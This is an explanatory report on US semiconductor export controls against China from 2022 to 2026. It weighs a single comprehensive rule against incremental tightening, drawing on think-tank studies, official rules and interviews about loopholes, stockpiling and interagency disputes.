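# Should the United States have imposed its chip export controls on China all at once? Comprehensive upfront rules versus incremental tightening

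## What did the United States restrict in 2022, and what has it added since?

On 7 October 2022 the United States began limiting China's access to the chips that run artificial intelligence and to the machines, parts and expertise needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rule that day and has issued more every year since. Several of the later rules were aimed at gaps in earlier ones, and BIS has also dropped or suspended a few.

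People who support the aim of the export controls disagree about how Washington should have imposed them. Some think it should have begun with a comprehensive upfront control, meaning one rule that restricts chips, memory, tools, parts and services with little notice. They argue that each round of controls warned Chinese companies about the next and gave them time to adapt and stockpile. Others defend incremental tightening, which starts with a narrower rule and widens it as gaps appear. They argue that allies needed persuading, that US companies needed some protection, and that officials could learn what a rule missed only by putting it into effect. Both arguments depend on what the 2022 rule covered and what it left out.

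### Chips and the machines that make them

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The work divides easily, so a chip that does thousands of simple sums at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. Developers usually use graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images, and link thousands of them in a data centre to train the largest models. A chip's value for AI therefore depends on its own speed, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and how fast its memory supplies it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in a stack beside the processor, is much faster than conventional memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the gain at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a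 second to 3.35 terabytes.

In 2022 the American company Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to a broker's estimate cited in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022).

Making equivalent chips at home is much harder than buying them. A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip up in layers on a disc of silicon. Deposition machines lay down thin films, lithography machines print patterns with light, etching machines cut the patterns out, and inspection machines look for flaws. The disc goes through this cycle many times. Each generation of the process is labelled in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area. At around 16 or 14 nm, manufacturers switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones, and the best AI chips are all made with processes more advanced than that.

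Few companies can build the machines for this. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) put the Dutch, Japanese and US share of the world's supply at 90 percent. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Applied Materials and Lam Research are American, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The machines also need constant repair and adjustment, much of it by the makers' own engineers, so governments can block service as well as sales.

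### How a licence requirement works

The United States rarely bans an export outright. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes products by their technical features and shows which destinations require a licence. Sellers apply, and officials judge each application under a published policy. For most of the 2022 controls, that policy is a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. CSIS says the licence requirement is therefore a ban in practice.

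Some export controls depend on the buyer or the intended use. The Entity List names organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only with a licence, and an end-use control applies when the seller knows that the goods will be used for a certain activity. A country-wide control applies to every buyer in the country, whatever the use. The 2022 rule relied heavily on country-wide controls, and the law firm Steptoe (2022) wrote that US regulations rarely single out one country in this way.

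The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between its commercial and military research. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, argues that this policy makes it harder to tell which items are for forbidden uses. Earlier experience also supported the change. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but according to CSIS, the centres got them through shell companies and kept building leading machines with them.

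The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, which US law would not ordinarily reach. For example, if a Shanghai firm designs an AI chip that meets the thresholds, a Taiwanese factory that makes it on machines using American technology needs a US licence to ship it if the factory knows the chip is bound for China. Because every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, Rasser and Wolf concluded that the 2022 rule covered every GPU in the world that met the thresholds.

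BIS can also regulate "US persons", which under the rule include citizens, permanent residents, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule. Nvidia and AMD disclosed such letters about their best chips at the start of September 2022, five weeks before the rule appeared.

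### The rule of 7 October 2022

The restriction on AI chips drew the most attention. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. The first was for computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security set this threshold at 4,800, which a chip reaches by performing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The bureau now calls this measure total processing performance (TPP). The second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, not counting traffic to memory. The control also covered computers containing such chips and, through the foreign direct product rule, chips from any country.

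BIS also required a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction, including spare parts, to Chinese factories making advanced chips. The rule covered factories making logic chips (the kind that compute) with three-dimensional transistors or at 16/14 nm or below, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nm half-pitch or below, or storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. A seller who did not know what a factory produced still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology.

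Eleven types of equipment, all deposition machines, needed a licence for sale to any Chinese factory. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, BIS's public briefing on the rule, explained that BIS had picked tools that only the United States produced.

The rule required US persons to get a licence before servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, or shipping or helping ship goods to them, even goods outside US jurisdiction. It also stopped American items from going into Chinese-made chipmaking tools. This was one of its widest provisions because it covered parts for both old and new generations of machines.

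BIS set separate controls for supercomputers, which it defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. It required a licence for a range of chips and computer parts bound for any such machine in China. It also extended the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the national supercomputing centres.

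BIS softened the rule in places. It reviewed licence applications for factories in China with American or allied owners case by case, instead of presuming denial. It also gave a temporary licence, valid until 7 April 2023, to foreign companies that used China only to assemble or test chips for customers elsewhere. BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them because of the control-list entries for chips.

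The 2022 rules left several gaps. They restricted a chip only if it exceeded the thresholds for both computing power and connection speed, so a designer could slow the connections, keep the computing power and go on selling. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers such chips. The rules put no new control on HBM sold separately. Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months. They also noted that the rules listed no tools specific to advanced memory, that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service Chinese fabs, and that Chinese toolmakers could still receive foreign-made parts from outside the United States. Renting computing power from data centres abroad stayed legal in most cases.

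Officials issued the text as an interim rule and asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for the chips.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The table gives the main published steps. It leaves out letters to individual companies.

| Date | Step | What it added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023, in force 17 November | Two rules, on chips and on tools | Adds a stricter chip test, more tools, more countries, and Chinese-owned buyers anywhere |
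| 5 December 2024 | Memory and tool rule | Adds HBM, more chipmaking tools, foreign-made tools for certain buyers, and 140 Entity List names |
| 13 January 2025, compliance due 15 May | AI Diffusion Rule | Adds worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some AI model weights |
| 16 January 2025 | Due diligence rule | Adds checks by contract chipmakers and packagers on whose chips they handle |
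| May 2025 | Announcement | Ends enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule before compliance begins |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Extends Entity List limits to companies that listed firms at least half own |
| 10 November 2025 | Stay | Suspends the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026 |
| 15 January 2026 | Licence policy | Moves some chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review |
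| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Adds a licence for data centres serving Chinese firms at scale and for chips going to five more countries; removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the chip control's connection-speed test with a measure of computing power per unit of chip area, which catches small but efficient chips. CSIS explains that chipmakers could easily satisfy the old test by understating a chip's connection speed or by selling chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) also required licences for chip sales to countries besides China, 43 by CSIS's count. BIS would normally approve these licences unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

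That headquarters test has outlasted most of the later rules. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China still need a licence, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note. The companion rule on tools removed the 2022 entry for deposition machines and moved its contents into broader entries covering more types of equipment, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* (2023) describes.

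Two years and two months after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The document also controlled "node-agnostic" tools, which serve both older and advanced production, and applied a foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Until then, as CSIS points out, an American toolmaker could lawfully supply an advanced Chinese fab from a plant overseas, provided no US person took part.

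The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the broadest in the series. It set up a tiered licensing system for the whole world, with compliance generally due four months after it took effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Three days after that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), under which contract manufacturers must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless the designer or the facts show otherwise.

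Over the next year, the United States mostly loosened its controls. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the affiliates rule that September but suspended it within six weeks (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) restored case-by-case review for some chips. An exporter must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product.

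The November 2026 rule moves back towards tightening. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts, including the new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The firm's lawyers describe the record since 2022 as a clear long-term expansion, "albeit in fits and starts". That seems fair for the list of controlled items, but less so for BIS's treatment of licence applications, which became less strict in January 2026.

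### Three meanings of "comprehensive"

Kendler called the October 2022 measures "both comprehensive and targeted". That description can be accurate because a control can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Controls vary in which items they cover, which countries and buyers they apply to, and how much notice they give.

The 2022 rule's item controls reached every stage of the supply chain, from finished AI chips back to the components of chipmaking machines, but they were selective within each stage. They covered only chips that met two criteria at once, restricted only one family of chipmaking machines country-wide, and did not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

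The 2022 controls covered every buyer in China, including Hong Kong, and almost no one elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, applied worldwide, but only to a short list of products. The affiliates rule added buyers but no products. The 2022 controls on chips applied to sellers in every country, while those on chipmaking tools applied mainly to American sellers, so Dutch and Japanese firms could keep selling similar machines.

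The 2022 rule took effect with little notice. The tool controls applied the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text, the limits on US persons five days later, and the chip and supercomputer controls after two weeks. When companies later asked for longer lead times, BIS argued in 2023 that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. Even so, it gave a month's notice for most of the 2023 changes and four months' notice for the AI Diffusion Rule.

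The October 2022 rule came with short legal notice, but Chinese buyers had warning. Washington had been discussing tool restrictions with the Dutch and Japanese governments since early 2021, the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public by September 2022, and Chinese firms were already buying tools well ahead of demand. A broader rule issued on the same day would have had the same problem. On paper, the rule took effect as quickly as advocates of a comprehensive upfront control ask for, but it did not cover HBM or most chipmaking tools, and it did not bind the foreign companies that could sell and service those tools.

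## What broader options existed in 2022, and why did officials choose a narrower rule?

In 2022, officials knew of plans to restrict chipmaking tools more broadly than their rule did, and some had helped write those plans. For AI chips, though, the rule went further than the best-known proposals from 2021.

### The proposals of 2021

Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told the online magazine The Wire China that two institutions outside government influenced the policy most. He named the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to study how AI affects national security, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both published detailed plans for export controls in early 2021, NSCAI in *Blueprint for Action* (2021) and CSET in Saif Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021).

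| | Khan | NSCAI | October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Block state, military and supercomputing buyers; allow civilian sales | Make sellers certify the use and report sales every quarter | Licence for any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial |
| Immersion lithography machines | Presumption of denial, jointly with allies | Presumption of denial, jointly with allies | No country-wide control |
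| Other chipmaking tools | Etching and inspection tools, among others, jointly with allies | Consider more tools after a review | Eleven types of deposition machine country-wide; any US item for advanced factories |
| Photomasks and photoresists | Presumption of denial, jointly with allies | None | US items only, and only for advanced factories |

Immersion lithography machines print through a thin film of water, which allows finer patterns. Chinese factories need them to mass-produce chips at 28 nm and below, and only Dutch and Japanese firms make them. Khan considered these machines China's most important weak point, along with the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the Dutch government had already stopped ASML from sending to China. Photomasks are the plates that carry a chip's pattern, and photoresists are the light-sensitive coatings that receive it. Factories use up photoresist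 as they make chips, so cutting off the supply would reduce China's existing production as well as prevent new factories.

Khan also projected that China would buy $1.1 billion of tools in 2021 for chips at 16 nm and below, $7.5 billion for 28 nm and below, and $9.6 billion for 45 nm and below. By these figures, a 28 nm cut-off would have affected nearly seven times as much trade in tools as the 16/14 nm line that BIS chose for logic chips. Khan rated a 28 nm cut-off as highly effective in at least the near term. He thought a 16 nm cut-off would be highly effective for longer because China was not yet making a serious attempt to build its own tools at that level.

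Khan thought there was little risk that a company would buy a node-agnostic tool for an older factory and move it to an advanced one, because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's staff to install them. That judgement looks less reliable now. As a precaution, he suggested refusing licences to any company that owned an advanced factory until it sold that factory. BIS instead applied its 2022 control factory by factory, so a company with one advanced factory could keep buying most tools for its others, unless the Entity List or another control prevented it.

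Khan also foresaw that a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company to rent computing power that it was not allowed to buy. He wanted cloud providers to check the identity and plans of large customers. BIS did not write a licence requirement for large-scale remote access until November 2026.

On AI chips, both proposals were much milder than the rule. NSCAI warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage the American industry, and mainly recommended that sellers certify that their best AI chips would not be used for mass surveillance. Khan pointed out that private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state spent about $15 billion a year subsidising its own chip industry. He feared that a broad ban would cost American firms income they could not replace.

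According to CSIS, officials adopted a broader control because military-civil fusion and shell companies had defeated bans aimed only at military buyers. Khan, by then in government, helped design it.

Both plans relied on allies. Khan wrote that all the producing countries should apply a control together or not at all, and he proposed research funding equal to the firms' lost margins to help persuade allied governments. NSCAI would have waited to see whether the Netherlands and Japan agreed on lithography, and whether existing controls were working, before considering more tools. Its plan therefore went further on lithography than the 2022 rule, but it was also incremental.

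Washington could act alone through the foreign direct product rule, which had already worked against Huawei in 2020, when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC complied. The United States used the rule again against Russia in February 2022. The Wire China reports that the China plan prompted its use against Russia, after Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party in late 2021 why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning for China. In October 2022 BIS applied the rule to AI chips but not to chipmaking tools. It extended the rule to tools in December 2024 but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

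A broader rule was legally possible in 2022, but officials objected to it on diplomatic grounds. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, still argues that a blanket use of the foreign direct product rule takes away the room to negotiate with allies, as he said in a June 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*.

### From plan to rule

Several of the outside experts joined the White House staff in 2021, including Khan; former CSET director Jason Matheny; Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, who led technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC); and former NSCAI research director Chris McGuire. The Wire China reports that even before Biden took office, they had instructions to work on chipmaking tools, and that the controls on AI chips extended that plan.

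According to a study by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, cabinet-level officials approved a technology strategy in the summer of 2021, and a first version of the controls was ready by the end of that year. The Wire China reports that Biden had signed off by early 2022, but the rule came out only in October. Both accounts rest mostly on interviews with people who took part, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that some may have described their own role too favorably. The accounts agree on the outline, so the dates are fairly secure, but the officials' motives are harder to check.

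In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted tougher controls, while the Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury wanted looser ones. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They preferred to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology as leverage, and warned that a cut-off would push Beijing to build its own supply. The NSC's side answered that Beijing was already trying to replace American suppliers, so dependence would not last.

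Biden sided with the NSC on whether to act but wanted a limited rule. Former officials recalled him telling his team to "use a scalpel" and "be surgical". On competition with China more generally, however, he told them to "go for the jugular".

That combination helps explain why BIS issued a rule that was severe for the items it covered but left out many others. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the dispute between agencies, together with industry lobbying, delayed the decision and made the rollout more cautious. It also says officials chose to update the controls gradually, every year, to keep up with advances in chips. Some of the later tightening was therefore planned from the start. But adjusting thresholds as chips improve is different from adding categories of equipment that the original rule left out, and it remains unclear whether officials expected to do both.

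The Carnegie Endowment and The Wire China differ on what the toolmakers wanted. Carnegie describes equipment companies as generally more supportive than chip companies, because they had less business in China. That is hard to reconcile with NSCAI's figure that China took 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment between 2014 and 2018. The Wire China's account seems more plausible. It reports that the three largest American toolmakers (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) protested that US rules were helping their foreign rivals, but cooperated enough to persuade many officials that narrow, targeted rules were sufficient. One person familiar with the discussions told the magazine that accepting this "may actually have been a mistake". But much of that lobbying came after October 2022, so it explains the slow widening of the tool controls better than the first list.

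Technical capacity probably mattered too. In 2021, *Technology Protection*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, found that the Commerce, Treasury and State departments all lacked the expertise to design such controls well. Commerce's committee of outside experts on emerging technologies did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. Former export control officials told The Wire China that setting the technical limits is the hardest part of the job. A longer list would have required officials to set more limits, increasing the risk of mistakes.

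Estevez says that before each major control, BIS considered its purpose, whether it would probably work, whether BIS could enforce it, what it would cost industry, whether it needed allies, and how China might retaliate. An immediate ban on most chipmaking tools would have done poorly on cost to industry and the need for allies. The omission of HBM is harder to explain. Neither The Wire China nor the Carnegie Endowment describes any argument about it in 2022, which suggests but does not prove that officials overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

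### Why October

Three things determined the timing. Talks with the Netherlands and Japan were going slowly. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, which was much more powerful than the A100 it was then selling, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by sending almost two hundred aircraft into the island's air defence zone and firing missiles into the surrounding sea.

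Officials told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to those exercises, but that the exercises made it easier to act. On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed licences to export the A100 and H100 to China.

Officials published the rule in October without waiting for the allies. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," Estevez said that month. He called the American controls a "down payment", meant to show the Dutch and Japanese that the United States would accept losses too. Khan had made nearly the same argument in 2021, saying that if Washington restricted its own tools, it could more easily ask two other countries to restrict lithography machines that American firms did not make. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to follow.

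### A larger lead and a small yard

Officials changed the goal of the policy as well as its tools. For years Washington had tried to stay about two generations ahead of China in chips, an approach officials called "n minus 2", and NSCAI still recommended it in 2021. On 16 September 2022 Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that, for technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ...".

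The new goal affects whether the limit should rise over time. If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, China is allowed to buy better chips each time American firms release a new generation. If the aim is instead the largest possible lead, the limit can stay fixed, and the gap widens as American chips improve.

Chhabra defends the change on historical grounds in a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He worked for the AI company Anthropic by then. He says that Western governments did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind during the Cold War, and that the two-generation idea spread after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable rival.

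The Carnegie Endowment gives a more technical reason. Officials believed that Chinese developers would soon be able to match a smaller number of new chips by combining enough older ones, so a fixed lead in individual chips would not give a lasting lead in AI. The October rule's limit on connection speed is consistent with that concern, because chips that exchange data slowly are harder to combine.

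Sullivan described the method as a "small yard, high fence", which meant restricting few technologies but restricting them tightly. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people", even inside the administration. Still, the aim of restricting few technologies was a reason not to ban all immersion lithography machines. Factories use 28 nm equipment to make chips for cars and household electronics, so such a ban would have made the controls much broader.

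HBM and rented computing power are different, because both feed directly into the large AI systems that Sullivan wanted to keep from China. He had even named memory alongside logic chips three weeks before the rule came out. Controlling both would have meant stricter limits on a technology the government was already targeting, which is consistent with "small yard, high fence." The slogan therefore cannot by itself explain why BIS did not write a broad rule on AI computing.

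### The case against waiting

In December 2022, Rasser and Wolf defended the rule's timing. They listed several of its faults but argued that delay was the bigger risk, and they disputed two reasons for holding back.

One argument for waiting was that American leverage would grow. The computing power needed to train the largest AI models was doubling about every ten months, so a later cut-off might hurt China more. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast Chinese technology well enough to pick the best moment, especially as China was hiding more of its progress. Researchers were also looking for methods that needed less computing power, and Chinese companies could rent it abroad, so American leverage might shrink instead.

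The other reason was that controls would push China to build its own industry faster. They accepted that Beijing would try harder, but pointed out that it had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015, that corruption had held back the sector, and that money alone would not supply the missing skills and components. They called it a realistic concern that foreign firms would design American parts out of their products, and said the administration had taken a calculated risk in accepting that possibility.

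Later events only partly supported their first reply. Chinese developers did find cheaper methods, but Estevez said in 2026 that they still regarded advanced computing power as their biggest shortfall, so the United States still had leverage. The better argument for speed is that every month of delay would have let Chinese companies buy more A100s and the first H100s, and add to their stockpiles of chipmaking tools.

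All of this supports acting in October 2022 over waiting for a complete agreement with allies, but it does not support leaving out measures that needed no agreement. BIS could have written a stricter chip test or applied the foreign direct product rule to HBM on the same day, although an HBM control would have angered South Korea, where the main producers are based. Rasser and Wolf were comparing an incomplete rule with a late one, while people who favour a comprehensive upfront control compare the incomplete rule with a fuller one published at the same time.

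Officials had also already taken about ten months to get from the first version of the plan to the published rule. According to both accounts, agencies spent that time arguing with each other and talking with allies, and neither account describes officials using it to draft a wider rule.

### What officials could not have known

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the rule. The officials who wrote the rule could not have counted on the demand that followed. In August 2022, Nvidia had told investors that a new licence requirement put about $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. Fortune (2023) reported that by October 2023 the AI boom had lifted Nvidia's market value to about $1 trillion.

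Inside the government, it was hard to argue for controls on the basis of AI. Chhabra recalls that the argument people understood most easily in 2022 was that the chips went into computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design. He says this was true, but such work needed too few chips for export controls to affect it much. The real case for controls rested on AI systems a year or two away, and he found it hard to get people to think that far ahead. Thea Kendler, the BIS official who presented the rule to the public, later told The Wire China, "We did the best we could with the information we had."

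That is a fair defence of where BIS set its thresholds. An official who expected a few hundred million dollars of sales a quarter could reasonably have treated a chip just below them as a minor problem.

It works less well for several of the omissions, because the warnings came early. Khan had described the cloud loophole in January 2021. NSCAI had said that any performance threshold for AI chips would need regular updating. Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with slower connections, about a month after the rule came out.

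The US government had also encountered one of the 2022 rule's gaps before. After the Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies kept supplying it on the grounds that goods not shipped from the United States were not US exports, Allen told The Wire China. The 2022 rule left toolmakers a similar opening through their overseas plants.

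## Why do critics say that step-by-step rules defeat themselves?

Critics of incremental tightening object to the gaps in each rule, but they also argue that Chinese companies use the time between rounds to buy early, find ways around the latest rule and replace foreign suppliers, so each new control achieves less than it would have at the start. Gregory Allen of CSIS has made this case most fully. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, and Dylan Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, have made versions of it.

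Critics make several arguments, some of which apply to any control imposed in steps, and others only to steps that come slowly or leave obvious gaps.

### Buying before the ban

A buyer who expects to lose access to a product has a reason to buy more of it now. Suppose a Chinese company needs 100 units of some component a year, learns that a ban is likely, and buys 250 a year for the two years before BIS acts. It uses 200 of its 500 units before the ban, and the remaining 300 last another three years. The company therefore runs short in the sixth year, whereas an immediate ban without warning would have left it short in the first.

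The answer changes a lot if the company's needs are growing:

| Yearly need | Bought before the ban | Used before the ban | Left over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 500 | 200 | 300 | Three years |
| 100 until the ban, then 100, 200, 400 | 500 | 200 | 300 | Two years |
| Doubling from the start: 100, 200, 400 | 500 | 300 | 200 | Six months |

The last row probably best fits a company training large AI models, since the largest models' need for computing power was growing at least that fast in 2022. The first row better fits a factory making older chips at a steady rate. The example also assumes that suppliers can deliver two and a half times the usual amount and that the company uses up what it buys. The second assumption holds for photoresists and many spare parts. AI chips and chipmaking tools last for years, so a company that buys them early can keep using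 them, but they fall further behind the newest versions each year.

Chinese companies have repeatedly bought ahead of new controls. Huawei acquired a multi-year stock of critical American chips before the United States tightened its Entity List restrictions in 2020, according to Allen's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (CSIS, 2024). Buyers needed little warning. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that Washington was likely to restrict HBM, and large-scale Chinese stockpiling had begun by early August, four months before BIS published the control. CXMT, China's strongest DRAM maker, reportedly started buying equipment to make HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested that such equipment was a logical next target.

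The CXMT case weakens the argument that better secrecy would solve the problem, because the company seems to have acted on public guesswork. It better supports a broad first rule, because commentators in 2024 would have had no next step to predict if BIS had controlled HBM and the equipment for making it in October 2022.

Defenders of the controls reply that stockpiles run down and early purchases only bring revenue forward. In the constant-need example, the seller delivers 500 units in two years and nothing in the next three. Over five years it sells as many units as it would have without a ban, and it gets the money sooner. Allen himself told The Wire China in late 2023 that people should separate the sales American companies had lost from those they had pulled forward. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had said it already held enough A800s and H800s for several years, so Nvidia's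 sales to it would have fallen even if Washington had lifted every restriction.

Both replies are right about the accounts, but the ban still takes effect years late. How much the delay matters depends on whether China can make a substitute before the stock runs out, in which case the buyer never goes short. Otherwise the stock only postpones the shortage, and the importance of the delay depends on how valuable those years were. The effect also differs by product. Allen estimated in December 2024 that Chinese factories had bought three to five years' worth of chipmaking equipment. A supply that long gives Chinese toolmakers a realistic chance to catch up on the easier machines. The same number of years would help less for a company that needs far more AI chips every year.

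### One update a year

Allen's second complaint is that Chinese customers and their suppliers look for legal loopholes all the time, while the US government manages only one update a year. He said this to Schneider and Patel on the day BIS published the December 2024 rules, in a discussion transcribed in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024).

He blamed the number of parties to each negotiation. Several American agencies, the chip industry and foreign governments all have to accept the text, which by December 2024 ran to more than 200 pages. BIS is also small. CSIS counts only a few hundred employees overseeing trillions of dollars of exports, and Allen told Congress in April 2025 that the bureau's budget had fallen, after inflation, since the China controls began.

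The 2022 rule covered DRAM factories at 18 nm half-pitch or below (half-pitch measures how tightly a chip packs its memory cells). According to Patel, CXMT responded by relabelling its 17 nm process as 18.5 nm. Relabelling takes a company almost no time, but BIS took 26 months to close the gap, which it did in December 2024 by specifying physical measurements, including the size of the memory cell.

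He also criticised the order in which BIS acted. Many of Huawei's chip factories were still missing from the Entity List in December 2024. One person familiar with the debate told the Financial Times that some of these plants were not yet operating, so it was unclear whether they would make advanced chips. Patel objected that a factory buys its machines before it makes chips. If TSMC were a Chinese company, he said, this approach would have Washington wait until its 2 nm chips reached customers in 2026, although TSMC would have bought the machines in 2025.

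Allen compared BIS's approach to a criminal trial, in which a defendant is presumed innocent until proven guilty. He preferred the way governments handle security clearances, where suspicion of spying is enough to remove someone's access, because by the time there is proof, the damage is done.

This is a good argument against waiting for proof, and for country-wide controls over controls that depend on what a particular factory is doing. It gives less support to a single comprehensive rule. Chinese lawyers would search a broad rule for loopholes too, and a longer text would give them more to search. A broad rule also takes longer to negotiate, which leaves more time for leaks. In the CSIS report, Allen recommended "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls, which he thought would usually work better than a highly complex policy that came too late. That is incremental tightening, but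 much faster than BIS practised it.

Critics who complain about speed could therefore support either a broad, simple rule in 2022 followed by quick corrections or a narrower rule that BIS corrected every few months. They would find it hard to defend a narrow rule with annual corrections, which is roughly what happened.

### Selling nearly everything or nearly nothing

In his best-known argument, Allen told The Wire China that a government could consistently choose either of two policies. It could sell China almost everything, on the grounds that American companies would earn more and spend the money on staying ahead. Or it could sell almost nothing, so that China lacked the technology it needed to remove American companies from its supply chains. He thought either policy made sense on its own terms, but that it was illogical to keep signalling that the United States meant to hold China back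 while still selling it the tools to succeed without American suppliers. The signal gives China a reason to replace American products, and the sales help it do so.

He thought the October 2022 rule had this effect, as did much of what the first Trump administration had done before it. Jim Lewis, another CSIS analyst, told GZERO Media's *Enter the chip wars* (2023) that only an embargo on every chip export, "instead of fussing around with export thresholds", would stop the sales. But he warned that taking a hard line with Nvidia could harm the American lead in chips. His embargo would have gone far beyond any proposal in the 2021 plans.

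The December 2024 rules contained a clear example of the inconsistency. BIS barred China from buying advanced HBM but left CXMT, one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making it, off the Entity List. Other controls still covered some of CXMT's purchases, but Allen called the decision baffling and argued in his report that there was little strategic reason to ban the memory while selling the machines that could produce it.

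The argument is strongest in cases like that one, where the goods still on sale help to make the restricted goods. It is weaker when a product is useful only for older chips, because selling it brings in revenue and does little for China's AI developers. CSIS lists limiting the cost to American industry as one of the controls' three aims, and officials pursued it by letting companies keep selling less advanced technology. Restricting only some sales in this way can be coherent, but it works poorly for node-agnostic tools, which a factory can buy for 28 nm production and use for 7 nm.

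Allen also told The Wire China that signalling without denial was "the worst of all possible worlds", but his own later evidence suggests this was too strong. In December 2024 he reported that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7 nm wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. He also quoted the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said his problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The partial policy had denied China something, though Allen thought prompter and better-aimed rules would have denied it far more.

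In April 2025, Allen told a House subcommittee that such policies came from compromise between agencies. They argue about whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack, he said, and then settle on "attack without the surprise". He considered this the worst choice available and said that the government made it repeatedly (Export Compliance Daily, *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities, House Panel Hears*, 2025).

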